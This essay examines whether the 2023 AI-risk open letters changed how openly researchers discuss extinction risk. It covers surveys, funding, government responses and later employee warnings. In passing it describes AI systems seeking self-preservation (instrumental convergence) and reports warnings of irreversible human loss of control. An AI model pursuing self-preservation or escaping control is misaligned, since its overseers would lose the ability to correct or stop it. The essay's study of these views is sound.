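The second experiment gave the critics some support. Participants who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the many hypotheses they were testing. In the third and largest experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction, and participants in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

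This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make ordinary people dismiss bias or job losses, but much weaker evidence about whether they draw attention away from those problems. The researchers asked every participant about immediate harms, which would remind anyone who had forgotten them. The critics also worried about where legislators spend their time and foundations their money, which the experiments did not measure. Hoes herself claimed only, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

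### Motives and money

The lab chiefs' signatures attracted the most suspicion. Amir Hajian of Arteria AI, a Toronto company, told Brownell that the warnings looked like "a way for Big Tech to build a moat around itself", because small companies cannot afford strict safety rules. Nature's editors suspected a different benefit, arguing that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry.

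These theories conflict, since Hajian expected the warnings to bring heavy regulation and Nature's editors expected them to prevent it. But a company could hope for rules that suit it and oppose the rest. Altman had called for government licences for the largest models, and had threatened to withdraw OpenAI from Europe over the EU's proposed AI rules before partly backing down, as DW noted.

None of this explains why Hinton signed after leaving Google, or why so many university professors signed. Some academics had ties to the labs (Samuel Bowman and Roger Grosse, for example, each listed both a university and Anthropic), but most listed only a university. Removing all 58 names from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would still leave more than 300.

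Professors can have financial interests too. Brownell reported that CAIS and FLI had both received money from Open Philanthropy, which had also given $30 million to OpenAI. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, were the foundation's main funders. Brownell described the two documents as part of a coordinated, well-funded effort to convince the public and lawmakers that AI threatens humanity. Kyunghyun Cho of New York University told her that the abundance of such funding had probably influenced what junior researchers chose to study. Brena had not known that the two groups shared a donor when he received his invitation, and he thought the links deserved more scrutiny.

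Anthony Aguirre of FLI replied that his organisation had received nothing from Open Philanthropy since 2020. He said FLI had passed the statement to people in its network because both groups wanted to reduce the risks of an unchecked race. Bengio said he was not affiliated with either organisation and did not consider himself part of effective altruism, the movement from which Open Philanthropy grew. CAIS did not reply to Brownell on the record.

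There clearly was coordination. Tegmark said so in his email, and CAIS stated in its preamble that it wanted to change what people felt able to discuss. The funding was harder to see. Moskovitz signed the statement, but the list identifies him only as the chief executive of the software company Asana. Shared funding doesn't make the signatories insincere, but it is a reason to be wary of treating the two documents as independent verdicts, especially since Bengio, Russell, Barto and Krueger, among others, signed both.

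Another complaint is that signing demanded little. Altman could call the risk of extinction a global priority and go on building larger models, so a lab head's signature is poor evidence of any willingness to slow down. The ease of signing was part of the attraction for employees, since CAIS wanted to make a difficult opinion easier to voice, but it also makes their signatures less revealing. A DeepMind researcher risked little by signing alongside the chief executive, and might even have hoped to please him. No one at Meta signed, though signatures from there would have been more revealing, because no senior colleague had made it safe to sign.

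## Whether researchers spoke more openly afterward

If the two documents brought existing concern into the open, researchers should have talked about extinction risk more freely after spring 2023. The people best placed to say whether this happened have said little about it. A year after the pause letter, Aguirre wrote that the heads of AI companies had since acknowledged the dangers in interviews, at conferences and before the US Senate, yet had sped up instead of pausing. He welcomed the new laws and summits on AI but did not claim that researchers found it easier to speak.

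In a 2025 newsletter about a later open letter, the Center for AI Safety said critics used to dismiss AI risk for its lack of mainstream scientific support, and took the range of new signatories as proof that "opinions are changing". A longer list can mean that more people are worried or that more of the worried are willing to sign, and the Center did not separate the two. In an interview excerpted in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, Geoffrey Hinton thought the biggest change of recent years was that people who are "hard to dismiss" now call AI dangerous. His example was Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. David Krueger describes the taboo on extinction risk mostly in the past tense.

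All of them organised or signed at least one of the documents, so they have a reason to want to believe it worked. Jacob Coxon, who spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic after both documents had appeared, gave a less favourable account when he resigned in September 2026. According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he heard the same people express fear. He is one witness, and he named nobody. But if he is right, the gap between private and public speech that Dan Hendrycks complained of in 2023 still existed three years later, at companies whose chief executives had signed the Statement on AI Risk.

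### From laughter to official concern

The change in how governments talked is easier to document. On 30 March 2023, the day after the pause letter became public, a reporter asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether the administration would regulate AI. She gave a routine answer about its existing blueprint for protecting people's rights. The reporter then quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. Jean-Pierre laughed along with the room and remarked on the reporter's delivery. "It sounds crazy. But is it?" he asked. She repeated that a comprehensive process was in place.

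Near the end of a 30 May briefing mostly about the federal debt, extinction came up again when a reporter asked whether President Biden agreed with the experts who had ranked the risk from AI with nuclear war and pandemics. Jean-Pierre replied soberly that AI was among the most powerful technologies of the time and that the country had to mitigate its risks before it could seize its opportunities (Rev, 2023). She didn't say whether the president agreed and never used the word "extinction". She also attributed the statement to "Elon Musk and CEOs", although Musk had signed only the pause letter and most of the statement's signatories were not chief executives.

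The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) presented the contrast as a rapid change of attitude at the White House, which is a little generous because the questions were so different. In March the reporter was half joking and quoted one man's prediction that everyone would die. In May he asked about a short, sober sentence signed by hundreds of respected people. Still, that difference was part of what CAIS wanted to achieve, since a question about a Turing Award winner's considered opinion is much harder to laugh at.

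CAIS also pointed out that the administration's new research plan called for work on the "existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence". But the White House released the plan on 23 May, a week before the statement, so the statement could not have prompted it.

The order of events in Britain raises the same difficulty. UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) records that on 24 May Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and discussed with them risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". All three men signed the Statement on AI Risk, published six days later. Sunak shared it on Twitter, adding that the government was "looking very carefully at this". STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI* quotes him telling broadcasters that the reports would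 concern people and that he wanted to reassure them.

Rishi Sunak was still using the Statement on AI Risk in the autumn. In a speech on 26 October (UK Government, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023), he quoted it word for word, after saying that "in the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity might lose control of AI completely. Sunak probably knew about the subject already, but the statement gave him wording he could use in a formal speech and attribute to somebody else. A nervous researcher could use it in the same way, and from October could cite a prime minister as well. Official transcripts cannot show whether many did.

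### How Bengio changed his mind

Yoshua Bengio, who had once argued against the worry in front of his own laboratory, has described how he came to share it.

In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio writes that he read Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* before its publication in 2019. He understood the argument that a superhuman AI might pursue goals its makers never intended, but only "intellectually". He still thought that human-level AI was decades or centuries away and that research was on a good course. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, he looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed than reassured. GPT-4 then showed clear progress in deliberate reasoning, which he had thought was missing, although the progress probably came from more computing power and data rather than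 any new principle. He revised his forecast for human-level AI to 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

Yoshua Bengio changed his mind because of the new AI systems. His concern grew over the winter and spring, so he signed the pause letter. Geoffrey Hinton changed his mind too. He used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years off or even further, he said in a remark that the Center for AI Safety quoted in June 2023, but "Obviously, I no longer think that." So the two most eminent signatories of the Statement on AI Risk had both changed their minds recently.

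Bengio also describes an obstacle that the threshold model leaves out. He writes that he had been "looking the other way" because it is painful for people who have built a career on doing good to consider that their work might be destructive. He does not mention fearing what colleagues would think. A list of a hundred names would not obviously help someone avoiding that thought, but seeing Bengio's name might, since he had faced the same discomfort and given in to it.

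His case does not rule out that others were voicing concerns they already held. A famous scientist may become worried because of a chatbot, and a junior researcher who has been worried for years may then speak up because the scientist did. Finding out how common that was would require knowing what ordinary researchers believed before and after.

### What researchers answered in private

AI Impacts, a research group that studies expert forecasts of AI, has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. The figures below come from its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, conducted before the 2023 documents, its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, conducted after them, and its *FAQ* about its methods.

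| | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | before both documents | October 2023, after both |
| Researchers contacted | about 4,271 | about 20,000 |
| Where they had published | two conferences | five conferences and a journal |
| Replies | 738 (17%) | 2,778 (15%) |
| Median chance of extinction or similar | 5% | 5% |

For the last row, respondents estimated how likely it was that progress in AI would wipe out humanity or leave people alive but permanently and severely disempowered. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered this question in 2023. Their mean answer was 16.2%, far above the median because a minority gave very high numbers. The remaining respondents received close variants of the question, for which the medians were 5% or 10%.

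Critics suspected that worried researchers were more likely to take part in the AI Impacts survey. AI Impacts replies that its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that about 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 finished the survey. The paper on the public event gives an example of strong self-selection: when researchers put an adapted version of the question to the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, the median answer was between 40% and 60%.

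Between the two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, Hinton left Google, and hundreds of scientists signed a statement about extinction, but the typical AI author's estimate did not change. If public talk of extinction grew while private estimates stayed the same, researchers seem more likely to have voiced concerns they already held than to have become more concerned. The unchanged estimate is the strongest evidence for this explanation.

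An unchanged median is not very strong evidence that researchers' level of concern stayed the same, because a median can stay the same while many estimates change. Suppose that 40 of 100 researchers put the risk at 1%, 20 at 5% and 40 at 10%. The median is 5% and the mean is 5.4%. If the 40 most worried then raise their estimates from 10% to 30%, and ten of the least worried raise theirs from 1% to 5%, half the group has become more worried and the mean has risen to 13.8%, but the median is still 5%.

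The other reason comes from a figure that AI Impacts uses to defend its survey. Among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median was also 5%. This shows that campaigners did not produce the result. But "very little" meant, in the survey's own example, that respondents could not remember thinking about the subject at all, so they can't have been hiding a fear of it. They were answering a question somebody had just asked them. Some researchers who spoke up after May 2023 may have had the same estimate as before and only then begun to take it seriously, which isn't quite the same as revealing a hidden view or being persuaded of a new one.

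AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and in October 2025 its results were still "coming soon". *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a more recent survey on policy, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. That is close to what FLI asked for in 2023, but without an earlier answer to the same question, the result cannot show a trend.

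### Concern without the arguments

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, and received 111 replies (about 10%). Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, and about 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

The other answers are less clear evidence that the field has accepted the subject as respectable. About 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both this statement and the earlier one. Another 42% thought that artificial general intelligence, which the survey defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists, was too far away to be worth worrying about. Most had never heard of "instrumental convergence",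 or knew only the name. It is the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas, which Krueger had complained about two years earlier.

Field recruited some participants from an AI safety fellowship and about 20 from his LinkedIn contacts, and he received so few replies that the percentages are rough. He also had no earlier survey to compare them with. Most importantly for judging the effect of the 2023 documents, he did not ask whether respondents would voice their concerns in public or what they thought their colleagues believed. It is much easier to agree on an anonymous form that researchers "should be concerned" than to tell a head of department that you are concerned yourself.

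### Speaking against an employer

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They listed dangers including human extinction. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism and to promise not to retaliate against employees who speak out. Six of the 13 withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

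OpenAI employees had signed the Statement on AI Risk alongside their chief executive, whereas the later letter said the companies had strong financial reasons to avoid proper oversight. The statement had made it safer to say that AI might kill everyone, but had done little to make it safer for employees to add that their employer was handling the risk badly.

In October 2025, FLI called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatories within days, including five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists in the world. Hinton and Bengio signed, but Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who had all signed the Statement on AI Risk as heads of their labs, did not. This is unsurprising, since the proposal would have outlawed what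 their companies were trying to build.

Employees spoke far more bluntly in September 2026. After Coxon announced his resignation in a thread whose most widely read post drew 24 million views, staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind issued their own warnings, several with numerical estimates. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a reported estimate of 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, assuming nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. It also cites a figure of about 50%, with no date, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind.

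This looks very much like Granovetter's cascade, with one person acting alone and others following once they had company. But several of the speakers had never been silent, which weakens the case for treating it as a delayed success of the 2023 statements. Nanda had signed the 2024 letter under his own name while at DeepMind. Paul Christiano, who backed Coxon's warning, had co-written an influential paper on AI safety with Amodei in 2016. His urgency was new, however. He said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). That suggests recent progress in AI had changed his estimate of the risk, so some of the speaking out also reflected changed views.

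The numbers are uncertain. Hinton, whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess", as Scribner (2026) reports in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. But the accuracy of the 10% figure hardly matters as evidence of openness, because a named employee of a leading lab stated it publicly, and it is much harder to play down later than a signature on a sentence about global priorities.

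Some employees still thought it was risky to speak about their own company's conduct. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, accusing them of breaking its rules on sensitive information. The three disputed this and feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety. OpenAI denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Outsiders can't easily judge who is right. Employees deciding whether to speak also have to guess, and may keep quiet even if OpenAI's account is true.

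In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. In March 2023, FLI had asked every lab to pause for six months at the same time, and no head of a leading lab signed the letter. Amodei's much smaller delay came only after three and a half years of further progress in AI.

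### Too many causes in one spring

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The pause letter became public on 29 March, Hinton's departure from Google on 1 May, and the Statement on AI Risk on 30 May. Newspapers covered all of these heavily, and Altman testified to the US Senate during the same period. If researchers talked about extinction more in June than in February, any or all of these events could be the reason.

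These events also influenced one another. GPT-4 helped persuade Bengio, who was then listed first among the pause letter's signatories. Hinton's resignation freed him to sign the statement, and his signature helped CAIS attract others. There may therefore be no good way to say how much of the change the statement alone caused. The pause letter is less likely than the statement to have caused any new openness about extinction in particular, since most of the signatories Struckman and Kupiec interviewed did not share that fear.

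Repeating the 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues in late 2023 would have shown whether language researchers' guesses about one another's views had changed. If researchers spoke up more while their guesses stayed the same, the documents must have worked in some other way, perhaps by showing that respected colleagues could speak without suffering for it.

The other comparison is between companies. Researchers at both Meta and Google DeepMind saw GPT-4 and the headlines, but only DeepMind's chief executive signed the statement. If his signature made a difference, DeepMind's researchers should have mentioned extinction in talks, papers and posts more often than Meta's did after 30 May, and by a wider margin than before. Even this test would be imperfect, because Meta's Yann LeCun mocked the idea of extinction from AI in public throughout, and researchers who worried about it may have avoided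 working for him.
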